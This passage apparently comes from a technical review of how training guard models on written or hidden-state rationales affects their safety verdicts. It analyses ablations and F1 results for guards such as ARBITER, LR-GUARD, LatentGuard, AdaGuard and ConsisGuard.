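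PerceptGuard's design should avoid the format mismatch. In a guard that writes its verdict as text, the first position of the answer may hold a rationale in training and a label in use. PerceptGuard's heads take their input from the same position in training and in use, and they never receive the rationale, so they can't come to depend on it. Training on rationales can affect the verdict only by changing the weights that the heads share with the text generator.

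The separate heads also keep the rationale tokens from diluting the verdict loss, because the rationale loss is averaged over its own tokens and the verdict loss is computed separately. But the two tasks can still interfere with each other. An appendix proves that adding the rationale loss improves a training step for the verdict if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction and the step is small enough, but it doesn't show that training meets these conditions.

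Some methods, such as the one in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, compress rationales into hidden states. Like PerceptGuard, they don't write out rationales when in use, but they keep some internal steps between the input and the verdict, which PerceptGuard does not.

### Adding one loss at a time

The researchers began with the verdict loss alone and added three others in turn. The relation loss compares the risk score of a whole request with the scores of its parts. For example, if a harmless picture and a harmless sentence together convey a threat, the whole should score at least 0.2 higher than either part. The rationale loss trains the model to write an explanation and verdicts. The intent loss trains it to recognize an attack's method, such as a jailbreak or splitting a harmful event into innocent-looking fragments.

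| Losses used in training | Request F1 | Reply F1 | Recall on Multi2AV-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 87.44 | 74.05 | 71.43% |
| Verdict and relation | 88.60 | 73.39 | 76.24% |
| Verdict, relation and rationale | 89.01 | 72.56 | 82.18% |
| All four | 88.98 | 74.83 | 86.06% |

On the researchers' own benchmark, the rationale loss helped the guard catch 654 more of the 11,024 attacks. Recall rose for ten of the eleven combinations of text, image, audio and video and stayed the same for the other. But the benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flags more of everything also scores higher. Request F1, which also penalizes false alarms, rose by only 0.4 points with the rationale loss.

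For replies, the guard clearly did flag more of everything. Two-thirds of the test replies come from SPA-VL, a set of conversations about images. The published error counts imply that about half of its 14,000 replies are unsafe, which gives these approximate rates:

| Losses used in training | Unsafe SPA-VL replies caught | Safe SPA-VL replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 81% | 45% |
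| Verdict and relation | 90% | 63% |
| Verdict, relation and rationale | 94% | 75% |

The rationale loss reduced missed replies by 294 but added 875 false alarms. The whole drop in reply F1 at this step comes from SPA-VL. Requests and replies have separate heads, so the request head may not have shifted in the same way, but a lower effective threshold could also explain part of its higher recall.

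The explanations may not account for the whole change, because the rationale loss also covers written verdicts, in some cases with separate verdicts for the text, the media and the two combined. Comparison with a model trained to write only those verdicts would show how much the explanations add.

Adding the intent loss brought reply F1 back up to 74.83 and raised recall on the benchmark to 86.06%. Recall rose most, from 81.64% to 94.87%, on adversarial attacks, which use optimized wording or altered speech to evade detection. It fell on two combinations of inputs, including text with audio (from 88.59% to 83.12%).

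The finished guard wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless multimodal requests, compared with 24.00% for GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard that writes its reasoning. The researchers did not test the partly trained versions on these requests, so the effect of the rationale loss on these false alarms is unknown.

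## Guard models that compress the rationale into hidden states

Unlike PerceptGuard, several guards published in 2026 learn from written rationales but use a few hidden states instead of text when they run. They are roughly 9 to 19 times faster than comparable guards that write rationales, with about the same F1. It is less clear whether learning to explain improved their verdicts. LR-GUARD could provide the best evidence, but it has no version trained without explanations for comparison.

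### Arguing both sides before the verdict

LR-GUARD learned from an earlier guard called ARBITER, which Islam and colleagues published in July 2026. Before its verdict, ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a "deliberation" that weighs the two. For the note to the neighbour, the safe argument might be that the user is joking, the unsafe argument that a note about burning a car is a threat of arson, and the deliberation that nothing in the prompt suggests a joke. The guard then states which argument is stronger and gives a final answer containing the label and the harmful words. It learns to mark those words from LEG's word labels.

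ARBITER's base model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, writes the training texts from the prompt without being given the label, whereas GPT-4o was given the label when it wrote GuardReasoner's. This avoids one-sided justification, but because the dataset's label determines the winner, a training example can contain a deliberation that favours "safe" followed by the winner "unsafe".

Some of that mismatch remains after training. Two annotators read ARBITER's texts for 200 prompts from AEGIS2.0. The deliberation agreed with the dataset's label about 80% of the time and with ARBITER's own verdict about 85% of the time. On the full test set, ARBITER's verdicts were right for about 86% of prompts. The verdict therefore doesn't always follow the deliberation, and it is probably right more often than wrong when the two differ. In some of these cases, the deliberation may have reached no decision within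 its limit of 40 tokens.

### A loss that averages each part separately

To keep the three texts from diluting the verdict, Islam and colleagues use a component-wise loss, which averages each part of the output separately and gives the parts these weights:

L = 0.1 · L(rationale) + 0.5 · L(winner) + L(label) + L(harmful words) + 0.1 · L(formatting) + 0.2 · L(alignment).

The label gets 37% of the weight given to the written output. The ordinary loss would give it only about 1%, because the three texts can take up to 88 tokens. The alignment term pulls the deliberation's hidden states towards those of the argument that matches the correct label and, for unsafe prompts, also towards those of the marked words.

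The researchers trained the same Llama in five ways, each on three datasets, and tested every model on all three. "Single rationale" means ordinary reasoning without the two opposed arguments. These are the averages of the verdict F1 scores:

| Training | Same dataset (3 tests) | Other datasets (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale, ordinary loss | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Single rationale, ordinary loss | 74.5 | 67.3 |
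| Single rationale, component-wise loss | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Two-sided rationale, ordinary loss | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Two-sided rationale, component-wise loss (ARBITER) | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With the ordinary loss, training a model on rationales and having it write them lowered F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons with the model that writes none. Switching to the component-wise loss raised F1 in 16 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points for single rationales and 6.5 for two-sided ones. That was enough to reverse the earlier drop and usually to score slightly above the model that writes no rationales. This is good evidence that long rationales can dilute the verdict's training signal.

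The type of rationale mattered much less. With the component-wise loss, two-sided rationales beat single ones in all six tests on other datasets, by 1.7 points on average, but were 0.4 points behind on the training dataset. ARBITER also outscored NVIDIA's rationale-first guards in three of four comparisons with the same Llama base. Those guards learned from single rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, but their training also used a different loss and updated all the model's weights, so the rationale format may not explain the difference in scores.

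ARBITER's average lead over the model without rationales is about 1.5 points, but the experiment doesn't show that the rationales caused it, because Islam and colleagues did not train a model without rationales using the component-wise loss. That model would still have to write the label, the harmful words and the formatting, so averaging the loss separately over each part might well help it too. The ablation scores also appear to come from single runs. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on AEGIS2.0, ARBITER scores 80.1 in the ablation but averages 78.9 over three seeds.

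The exact weights matter little. On development prompts from AEGIS2.0, F1 was 88.1 with every weight set to one and 87.9 with ARBITER's weights. Cutting only the label's weight to 0.05 left F1 at 88.2, probably because the model still learned the same decision from the winner, which agrees with the final label on 99.5% of prompts.

Removing the whole winner term lowered average F1 by 1.1 points on other datasets but raised it by 0.7 on the training dataset. Removing the whole alignment term lowered it by 1.5 points on other datasets and raised it by 0.6 on the training dataset.

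### Thirty-two tokens in place of three texts

Writing the arguments makes ARBITER about ten times slower than a guard without rationales. In October 2026, the same team replaced the written arguments with hidden states in LR-GUARD, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*.

LR-GUARD adds 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe argument, eight for the unsafe argument and 16 for the deliberation. The tokens are the same for every prompt, but the hidden states at their positions depend on the prompt. The model computes all these states in one pass, then writes which argument won and the final answer.

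The researchers train LR-GUARD to use these states in place of the text, with ARBITER, now frozen, as the teacher. One loss pulls LR-GUARD's states for each stage towards ARBITER's states for the corresponding text, and another pulls its label probabilities towards ARBITER's. If ARBITER's verdict is wrong, the researchers drop the label and deliberation targets and give the two arguments a quarter of their usual weight. They also train LR-GUARD directly on the dataset's labels and marked words, with the component-wise loss.

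The remaining loss trains LR-GUARD to reconstruct the teacher's texts. Training updates only two adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaves the underlying Llama frozen. The guard adapter produces the hidden states and the verdict. The reconstruction adapter writes out an argument or the deliberation when an operator asks for it. In use, this adapter runs only after the verdict and can't change it.

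### How reconstruction can change the verdict

During training, however, the reconstruction loss affects the part of the model that gives the verdict. As the guard adapter processes the prompt and the 32 tokens, each layer stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. The reconstruction adapter starts from these vectors and predicts the teacher's text one token at a time. The loss grows with each token it predicts badly.

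The gradient of that loss passes back through the reconstruction adapter to the stored keys and values. LR-GUARD doesn't block it there, so it continues into the guard adapter and the embeddings of the 32 tokens. Training adjusts both to make the texts easier to reconstruct. When the guard later writes the winner, it uses keys and values that the same adapter and embeddings produce. Learning to explain could therefore improve the verdict or interfere with it.

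The reconstructed texts closely resemble the teacher's, with an average semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, but reconstruction might not require much from the 32 states. The stored vectors also cover the prompt, so the reconstruction adapter can use it when writing an argument. A model with access to the prompt alone might produce texts nearly as similar.

### LR-GUARD compared with its teacher

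The table gives F1 on the unsafe class, as means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Trained on → tested on | ARBITER | LR-GUARD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 → AEGIS2.0 | 87.23 ± 0.31 | 88.00 ± 0.55 | +0.77 |
| AEGIS2.0 → WildGuardMix | 84.23 ± 0.41 | 82.91 ± 0.62 | −1.32 |
| AEGIS2.0 → ToxicChat | 71.81 ± 0.27 | 70.38 ± 0.53 | −1.43 |
| WildGuardMix → AEGIS2.0 | 81.85 ± 0.10 | 82.28 ± 0.15 | +0.43 |
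| WildGuardMix → WildGuardMix | 89.10 ± 0.20 | 88.87 ± 0.19 | −0.23 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 67.98 ± 0.84 | 69.25 ± 1.05 | +1.27 |
| ToxicChat → AEGIS2.0 | 78.86 ± 1.08 | 79.36 ± 0.51 | +0.50 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 73.39 ± 0.58 | 73.80 ± 0.54 | +0.41 |
| ToxicChat → ToxicChat | 82.30 ± 0.39 | 83.69 ± 0.42 | +1.39 |

LR-GUARD has a higher mean than ARBITER in six of the nine settings, but the average change is only 0.2 points. It therefore keeps ARBITER's accuracy without writing the texts. When processing one prompt at a time, it takes about half a second to give a full answer, while ARBITER takes almost ten seconds.

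The researchers didn't test LR-GUARD without the reconstruction loss, so the results don't show that learning to explain improved its verdicts. LR-GUARD also differs from its teacher in several other ways that could raise F1. Learning from another model's label probabilities often helps by itself, and the researchers discard the teacher's verdict whenever it is wrong.

LR-GUARD has no label-only run either. The closest substitute is the model without rationales in ARBITER's ablation, which uses the same base model and datasets. LR-GUARD averages 1.5 points higher over the nine settings, but it also uses the component-wise loss and a teacher.

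A fair test would only require retraining LR-GUARD with the reconstruction gradient stopped at the stored keys and values. The reconstruction adapter would still learn to write the texts, but its loss could no longer change the guard. Any consistent difference in F1 between this version and the original would then come from learning to explain.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) did remove a similar loss from a 4-billion-parameter guard that also reasons in hidden states. The loss trains the model to reconstruct short summaries of the user's intent and the applicable rules from those hidden states. They describe it as complementary and consider only two other losses indispensable. One trains the verdict directly, and the other matches the guard's hidden states at the start of the verdict to those of a teacher that reasons in text. Removing the matching loss lowered accuracy by nearly 20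 points. So in the one guard with this ablation, matching the teacher's hidden states mattered far more than reconstructing its explanation.

### Swapping hidden states between prompts

The LR-GUARD paper also tests whether the 32 states influence the verdict. For each test prompt, it replaces these states at every layer with those from another prompt of similar length that the guard had classified correctly, then measures the change in the probability of the correct label.

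The probability of the correct label rose on average when the other prompt had the same label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label. This is stronger evidence than Na's probe provides for GuardReasoner, because the researchers changed the states and measured the effect.

The swap doesn't show that the states contain arguments. If all 32 only marked a prompt as "unsafe", swapping them would have much the same effect. The rise with same-label states is also unsurprising, because every replacement came from a correctly classified prompt and some of the prompts that received them were misclassified. Replacing only the eight states for the safe argument would be more informative. If they do encode an argument that the prompt is safe, states from a prompt with a strong innocent reading should make the guard more lenient, even if the source prompt was unsafe overall.

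### Replacing written steps in stages

CoLaGuard, which appeared in May 2026 in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, computes its hidden steps one after another. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama first learns from the GuardReasoner corpus to write full rationales. Each of the next six training stages replaces one more written step with a hidden step, starting with the first. A final stage removes any remaining text.

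At each hidden step, the model's last hidden state becomes part of its next input. Llama normally receives word embeddings, which are quite different from raw hidden states, so CoLaGuard mixes 60% of the hidden state with 40% of an average embedding of the words the model predicts are likely to come next. The hidden steps have no target text, so they are trained only on how well the model then predicts the remaining rationale and the labels.

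CoLaGuard's average F1 on prompts and replies is 83.78, almost exactly the 83.77 of a GuardReasoner that writes its rationales. There is no label-only control with the same base model and data. These are the nearest comparisons:

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, label-only | 75.55 |
| CoLaGuard with no hidden steps in use | 80.92 |
| CoLaGuard with two | 82.31 |
| CoLaGuard with four | 82.43 |
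| Version trained and run with unmixed hidden states | 81.82 |
| CoLaGuard with all six | 83.78 |

Without any hidden steps, CoLaGuard still scores 5.4 points higher than Llama Guard 3. The paper attributes this lead to training on rationales, but Llama Guard 3 also wasn't trained on the labels in the GuardReasoner corpus. Na's Llama models are much smaller, but on that corpus the label-only model reached the same F1 as the rationale-first one, so the labels could account for most of the 5.4 points.

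The further 2.9 points from the six hidden steps may also overstate the steps' value, because by the end of its training CoLaGuard always had six steps before the labels. Removing them at inference creates the kind of mismatch with training that Ant Group's researchers blame for DT-Guard's losses. A Llama trained on the same labels without hidden steps might score considerably higher than 80.92.

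### LatentGuard's label-only control

*LatentGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than GuardReasoner and DT-Guard, includes the control that the other two papers lack. Its guard, published in August 2026 and renamed RealGuard in an October revision, also replaces written reasoning with hidden states in stages, starting with the reasoning about the prompt, then about refusals, and finally about the reply. In use, the guard stops reasoning once the probability of a token that ends the reasoning exceeds 0.7. The largest model takes 1.6 hidden steps on average.

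LatentGuard can also explain a verdict on request, through a separate decoder. Here Liu and colleagues do stop the gradient before it reaches the guard, so training the decoder can't change the guard or account for any improvement in its verdicts.

The decoder results also suggest that such explanations depend little on hidden states. An evaluating model judged 87.7% of the explanations for the largest guard acceptable, compared with 83.8% when a decoder had only the prompt and reply. LR-GUARD's reconstruction adapter could probably also reconstruct much of the rationale from the prompt alone.

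Every version of LatentGuard starts from a released GuardReasoner. Liu and colleagues trained each one further with hidden steps, with labels alone, or with written rationales. The table gives F1 averaged over harmful prompts, refusals and harmful replies:

| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, before further training | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Further training on labels alone | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
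| Further training on written rationales | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Hidden steps, introduced all at once | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Hidden steps, introduced in stages (LatentGuard) | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

LatentGuard scores 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 points higher than the label-only control at the three model sizes. These gains are probably not chance, because LatentGuard's average varies by less than 0.2 points across three seeds. But they don't measure the value of learning from rationales, because the label-only control also began as a GuardReasoner and had already learned from the whole rationale corpus.

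Much of the advantage comes from detecting refusals. LatentGuard's F1 on refusals is 2.6 to 3.0 points higher than the control's at every model size. On harmful prompts and replies together, its average gain is only 0.5 points in the smallest model, 0.7 in the middle one and 1.7 in the largest.

The training schedule may also have put the controls at a disadvantage. LatentGuard trains for ten passes over data that GuardReasoner has already learned from, and the controls use the same settings. In the largest model, further training on labels lowered F1 by 1 point, and further training on written rationales lowered it by 0.3 points. A shorter schedule might have avoided both losses. The largest LatentGuard beats the unchanged GuardReasoner by 1.1 points, about half its lead over the label-only control.

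Written rationales did not consistently do better than labels. They were 0.5 points ahead in the smallest model, 0.2 behind in the middle one and 0.7 ahead in the largest. These differences are about as small as the one Na found, although here even the label-only models had already learned from rationales.

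## Guard models that must apply a policy supplied at run time

Most of the guards described so far learned a single notion of harm from their training labels. Operators often need different rules, because a coding forum and a crime-fiction site don't forbid the same things. Some guards therefore receive the operator's policy as text with each prompt, so the operator can change the rules without retraining. Rationales made no measurable difference to Na's small Llama when the labels were fixed, but they may help more when a guard has to work out how to apply an unfamiliar policy.

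### A policy with an exception

Suppose a crime-fiction site gives its guard model this policy: "Block threats to people or property, unless a character makes them in a story." One user asks for a note telling a neighbour that his car will burn if he parks there again. Another asks for a scene in which a character leaves the same note. Only the first request breaks the policy. If the site deletes the exception, the second request breaks it too, although its wording hasn't changed.

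When the policy is supplied at run time, the correct verdict depends on that policy as well as the prompt, whereas with a fixed list of harms it depends only on the prompt. For example, if a policy blocks threats unless a character in a scene makes them, the guard has to determine whether the text contains a threat, whether a character makes it, and whether the exception therefore applies. A written rationale can record the first two answers before the guard works out the third. It also makes a new kind of error possible, because the rationale might state that the exception applies while the verdict still blocks the scene.

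A guard trained on only one policy can ignore the policy text without making more errors in training, because the text is the same in every example. It may learn that threats are unsafe and block a scene that contains one even when the policy supplied at run time permits it. Rationales that refer to the rules might teach it to consult the policy.

### NVIDIA's test on custom policies

The experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA is a good test of this idea. In training, their 8-billion-parameter Llama always received WildGuardMix's own list of harms with the prompt. They then tested it with other policies from two collections. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, prompt injection, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has five settings, such as games and films, where the policy may permit slurs or graphic descriptions that ordinary safety labels forbid.

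These are the F1 scores:

| Training | Answer in use | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label | 0.832 | 0.885 | 0.818 |
| Rationales only | Rationale, then label | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Half and half | Label | 0.847 | 0.889 | 0.832 |
| Half and half | Rationale, then label | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.865 |

The DynaGuardrail column averages the four scores in the paper's appendix. The paper's summary gives a lower figure for the label-only model, 0.871, which doesn't match those scores. Using it would make the small loss from rationales look like a small gain.

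The whole benefit on custom policies therefore comes from CoSA, where rationales raised F1 by 6.4 points. For the half-and-half model, training partly on rationales added 1.4 points on CoSA when the model answered immediately, and writing a rationale added another 3.3. Writing a rationale added nothing on the standard benchmarks. Llama scored 0.822 on CoSA before any fine-tuning, so training on labels alone did not improve its handling of these policies, as one would expect if the guard had learned to ignore the policy text.

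Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the weak result on DynaGuardrail to its overlap with the harms in the training data. But rationales changed F1 by only +1.9 points on the ban on financial advice and −0.4 points on the ban on tax advice, even though WildGuardMix's list has no rule against either. Rationales may help less with a plain ban than with a policy that permits something usually forbidden.

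CoSA is also very small. In one of its settings, several models have an F1 of 0.944 (34/36) or 0.973 (36/37), so that setting probably has only 18 or 19 violating prompts. The rationale-only model's CoSA score had a standard deviation of 2 points across four sets of sampled answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and reported the same trend. Rationales raised its CoSA score from 0.818 to 0.837 but lowered its DynaGuardrail score from 0.844 to 0.830. On the policy banning tax advice, F1 fell from 0.874 to 0.745. The average gain over both collections was only 0.3 points, compared with 2.3 on the standard benchmarks.

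### How many rationales, and how long

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained Llama on smaller random samples of the examples with rationales. Except for the full set, each score averages four samples:

| Examples with rationales | F1 on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 0.841 |

With 5,000 examples, the model slightly outscored the label-only model trained on the full set of about 87,000. The researchers conclude that rationales make training more data-efficient, but they trained no label-only models on the smaller samples. A label-only model might level off at 5,000 examples too.

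The curve also partly reflects how long the models trained. Each model made five passes over its data in batches of 32, so the one with the smallest sample, 500 examples, received only about 80 updates. It scored below Llama without fine-tuning (0.774). Training on 500 examples for 50 passes raised F1 to 0.828, the same as training on 2,500 examples for five passes. The model trained for 50 passes also scored 0.860 on CoSA, compared with 0.818 for the label-only model trained on the full set. A few hundred rationales may therefore be enough to teach a guard to use the policy.

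To test whether the length of rationales matters, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its rationales from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15. The guard trained on the short rationales and the original guard both scored 0.841 on standard benchmarks. They also tied on DynaGuardrail, but on CoSA the guard trained on short rationales scored 0.837 and the original scored 0.882. One sentence is enough to name a familiar harm but may be too short to work through a rule and its exception. Full rationales increased the time per item by 171%, and single sentences increased it by 35%.

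Training on more varied rules improved the results. The researchers added 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot had instructions about which topics to discuss, with a rationale for each judgment. CoSA F1 rose from 0.837 to 0.867 with short rationales and from 0.862 to 0.909 with full ones. The researchers did not train a label-only model on the same conversations, so it isn't clear how much of this gain depends on the rationales.

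### Roblox's guard without its rationales

In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for the gaming platform Roblox on several policies at once. They kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of merging them, and added synthetic examples based on Roblox's rules. About two-thirds of the 384,233 training examples include a rationale from DeepSeek-R1. They varied the order of the rationale, label and category between examples so that the guard wouldn't depend on one format.

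They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same examples with every rationale removed:

| Test set | F1 with rationales in training | F1 without | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 replies | 86.0 | 81.6 | −4.4 |
| HarmBench replies | 85.7 | 81.8 | −3.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 67.0 | −3.3 |
| SafeRLHF replies | 69.9 | 71.0 | +1.1 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 87.6 | +1.2 |
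| RobloxGuard-Eval | 79.6 | 82.3 | +2.7 |

Removing the rationales lowered F1 by an average of 1.1 points across all 13 test sets. This probably measures the effect of training on rationales, because the developers' speed test allows only 20 output tokens, too few for most rationales. The developers report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Rationales did the most harm on RobloxGuard-Eval, the test of Roblox's own policy. Nandwana and colleagues suggest that this test and SafeRLHF contain more straightforward violations, where pattern matching is enough. This explanation fits poorly with their description of RobloxGuard-Eval as a test of fine-grained, nuanced categories.

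The guard also seems to have learned Roblox's policy mostly from examples. When the developers trained it without the synthetic data, using only the public datasets and their rationales, F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6 to 20.3, although the guard still received the policy with each item. Some of the drop may come from badly formatted answers, since the same model produced no valid output on HarmBench. Even so, training on rationales from three public datasets did not enable the guard to apply a new policy reliably.

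### Learning when a rationale is worth writing

AdaGuard, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues at Capital One published in October 2026, receives a list of policies and gives a separate verdict on each. It can write rationales for all the policies, none of them, or only those it predicts will be hard to apply to the current prompt. The reference labels for difficulty are based on sampled verdicts from three other models, with less agreement indicating a harder policy.

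The guard learns when to write a rationale through reinforcement learning, with a reward that compares its verdict after a rationale with its immediate verdict. A rationale that corrects a wrong verdict earns 1.5 points, while an unnecessary rationale on an easy policy earns 0.8. Without a rationale, a right verdict earns 1.0 and a wrong one loses 0.5.

These numbers imply a rough break-even point. Suppose a rationale would correct the verdict with probability p, and the immediate verdict is otherwise right. Writing one is better if

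1.5p + 0.8(1 − p) > −0.5p + 1.0(1 − p),

which means p must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. The real threshold is different, because some rationales do harm and the full reward has other parts. One part penalizes skipping the rationale on a policy labelled hard. Another uses a language model's rating of the rationale, but even an excellent rationale can't make an unnecessary one pay better than a correct immediate verdict.

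The version of AdaGuard built on a small Gemma 4 model wrote rationales for 32% of new policies, and the one built on NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano wrote them for 36%. Near the end of training, 23% of the Gemma version's rationales corrected a wrong verdict and 17% made a correct one wrong. For the Nemotron version, the figures were 20% and 18%. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two sampled answers, even without a rationale, so the net gains of six and two points are better evidence than the totals.

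The table compares the Gemma version's three modes. F1 is for the new policies, while output and time are averages over all the tests.

| Rationales | F1 | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.6 | 116 | 2.6 |
| Always | 88.2 | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| When the guard predicts difficulty | 88.2 | 669 | 7.5 |

Writing rationales added 1.6 points when the policy was supplied at run time, but only 0.2 on the fixed safety benchmarks. Most of the gain came from hard policies, where rationales raised the fully trained Nemotron version's F1 from 21.8 to 44.9. F1 on easy policies hardly changed.

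Other guards built for run-time policies did not benefit in the same test. DynaGuard, which is unrelated to the DynaGuardrail collection, scored 79.6 without rationales and 79.4 with them. OpenAI's safeguard model scored 86.7 at its low reasoning setting and 77.7 at its high one.

To test the reward, Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained versions without the comparison to an immediate verdict, which rewards useful changes to the verdict. These versions soon wrote a rationale for nearly every policy and reached an F1 of about 80, counting each policy's verdict separately. With the comparison but no quality rating, the guard wrote rationales for 25% of policies and scored 78.1. With both, it wrote them for 37% and scored 80.0. The comparison therefore saved computation but did not make the guard more accurate than one that nearly always explains.

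The test policies are also less novel than they sound. The researchers sorted about 130 harm categories into 20 clusters and held out one category from each cluster, so closely related categories stayed in the training data. Many of the policies contain exceptions, but the main results group policies by difficulty, so the effect of exceptions is unknown.

### Thinking under changing rules

*GMP* tests general models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each permitting everything it doesn't forbid. The rules for an esports chat, for example, forbid insults about gender but allow most others, while those for shopping reviews forbid all insults. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules. *GMP* suggests that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. Part of the difference could also arise because the esports rules forbid less,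 which makes violations rarer. A model with the same error rates under both sets of rules would then have lower precision on the esports rules.

The developers recommend turning thinking mode off for moderation, on the strength of this comparison:

| Model | Thinking | Fixed list, macro F1 | Changing rules, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Off | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | On | 0.47 | 0.65 |
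| GLM-4.5 | Off | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | On | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Thinking clearly lowered scores only on the fixed list, where the model has to name every category of harm in a text. Under changing rules, it raised DeepSeek's score by five points and lowered GLM's by two. *GMP* calls this benefit marginal, yet it describes an average gain of three points from adding two worked examples to the prompt as a consistent improvement. The results are therefore good evidence against thinking on fixed lists but weak evidence against it for supplied policies. The delay is a stronger objection, since thinking raised DeepSeek's average response time from about 10 seconds to 70.

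### Verdicts that don't follow from their rationales

A rationale can help a guard apply a policy only if the verdict depends on it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the verdict can contradict the rationale. In over-enforcement, the guard blocks text that its rationale describes as permitted. In under-enforcement, it allows text that its rationale describes as a violation. The crime-fiction guard would over-enforce if its rationale attributed the threat to a character and it still blocked the scene.

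A language model rates, from 1 to 10, how correctly a rationale applies the policy and how well the verdict follows from the rationale. A weighted average of the two ratings gives a consistency score. DeepSeek-R1 writes training rationales from the policy, the text and the correct verdict. The researchers discard those with low scores and train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the rest.

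They then try to strengthen the link inside the model. They identify the attention heads that most influence the rationale and those that most influence the verdict, and add up each group's average activations to get two vectors, v_R and v_Y. An extra loss pulls these towards reference vectors, marked with asterisks, from examples with high consistency:

L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖².

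The last term is zero whenever the first two are. It adds a penalty when the two vectors miss their references in different directions.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including a version trained with a preference method (DPO) in place of the extra loss:

| Version | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsisGuard | 81.6 | 81.7 | 9.39 | 9.41 |
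| Without the extra loss | 81.1 | 80.8 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Without the DeepSeek-R1 rationales | 75.9 | 77.9 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| With preference training | 80.7 | 80.9 | 9.65 | 9.71 |

A more consistent guard isn't necessarily more accurate, because its verdict can follow from a rationale that misreads the policy. Preference training produced the most consistent guard but not the most accurate one. Leaving out the DeepSeek-R1 rationales lowered F1 by about four to six points, but the resulting guard was at least as consistent as the one trained without the extra loss.

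Wang and colleagues' results on selecting training rationales support the same conclusion. F1 fell by about 1.6 points when they stopped checking whether a rationale applied the policy correctly, but by only 0.7 when they stopped checking whether the verdict followed from the rationale.

The consistency scores are rough. The original Qwen model scores 8.02 on prompts in one comparison and 8.39 in another, with the same F1 in both. That difference is larger than the 0.28 points gained from the extra loss. The rating instructions also deduct points when a rationale overlooks context and so leads to a misjudgment, so the score partly measures whether the verdict is right. This could explain some of the paper's finding that F1 is lower on items with low consistency, though hard items could also lower both.

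Wang and colleagues used one policy with 25 risk categories throughout and tested on standard benchmarks, so they did not measure how often verdicts and rationales diverge when the policy changes. They also did not train a label-only version of their guard.

Making the verdict agree with the rationale could reduce accuracy if the rationale is less reliable than the verdict. This seems to be the case in ARBITER, the guard model that generates arguments for both sides before its verdict.

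## Training a safety model to rewrite harmful text

Training a safety model to write safe versions of harmful texts might teach it what makes them harmful, which could improve its judgments. There appears to be no published study that tests this by comparing versions of the same base model trained with and without rewriting.

Related experiments address three claims: that explaining what is harmful improves a rewrite, that learning to rewrite improves a safety model's verdicts, and that training the model on rewrites as labelled examples improves its verdicts. Only the experiments on labelled examples compare verdicts before and after the extra training, and their controls are incomplete.

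### Explaining before rewriting

Researchers call rewriting toxic text to make it non-toxic "detoxification". In *DetoxLLM: A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) had ChatGPT write non-toxic versions of toxic posts and explain why the originals were toxic. They then fine-tuned T5, BART and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to rewrite such posts, with and without the explanations. In the table, "non-toxic" is the share of rewrites that a separate classifier labels non-toxic, and "similarity" measures how close the rewrite's meaning is to the original's, on a scale up to 100.

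| Training | T5, non-toxic | T5, similarity | BART, non-toxic | BART, similarity | LLaMA-2, non-toxic | LLaMA-2, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only | 75.4% | 54.3 | 83.0% | 52.2 | 92.0% | 55.7 |
| Explanation, then rewrite | 74.1% | 40.6 | 87.3% | 38.1 | 95.9% | 58.1 |
| Explanation and rewrite as separate tasks | 68.3% | 77.0 | 85.8% | 68.1 | – | – |

Explaining first made LLaMA-2's rewrites less toxic. Their similarity score rose by 2.4 points, but BERTScore, another measure of shared meaning, fell from 91.8 to 88.2, so whether they lost meaning depends on the measure. The two smaller models' rewrites clearly lost meaning. On a second test set, which includes rewrites by people, explanations changed the share of LLaMA-2's rewrites that were non-toxic by only 0.15 points, so the drop in toxicity may be specific to the first set.

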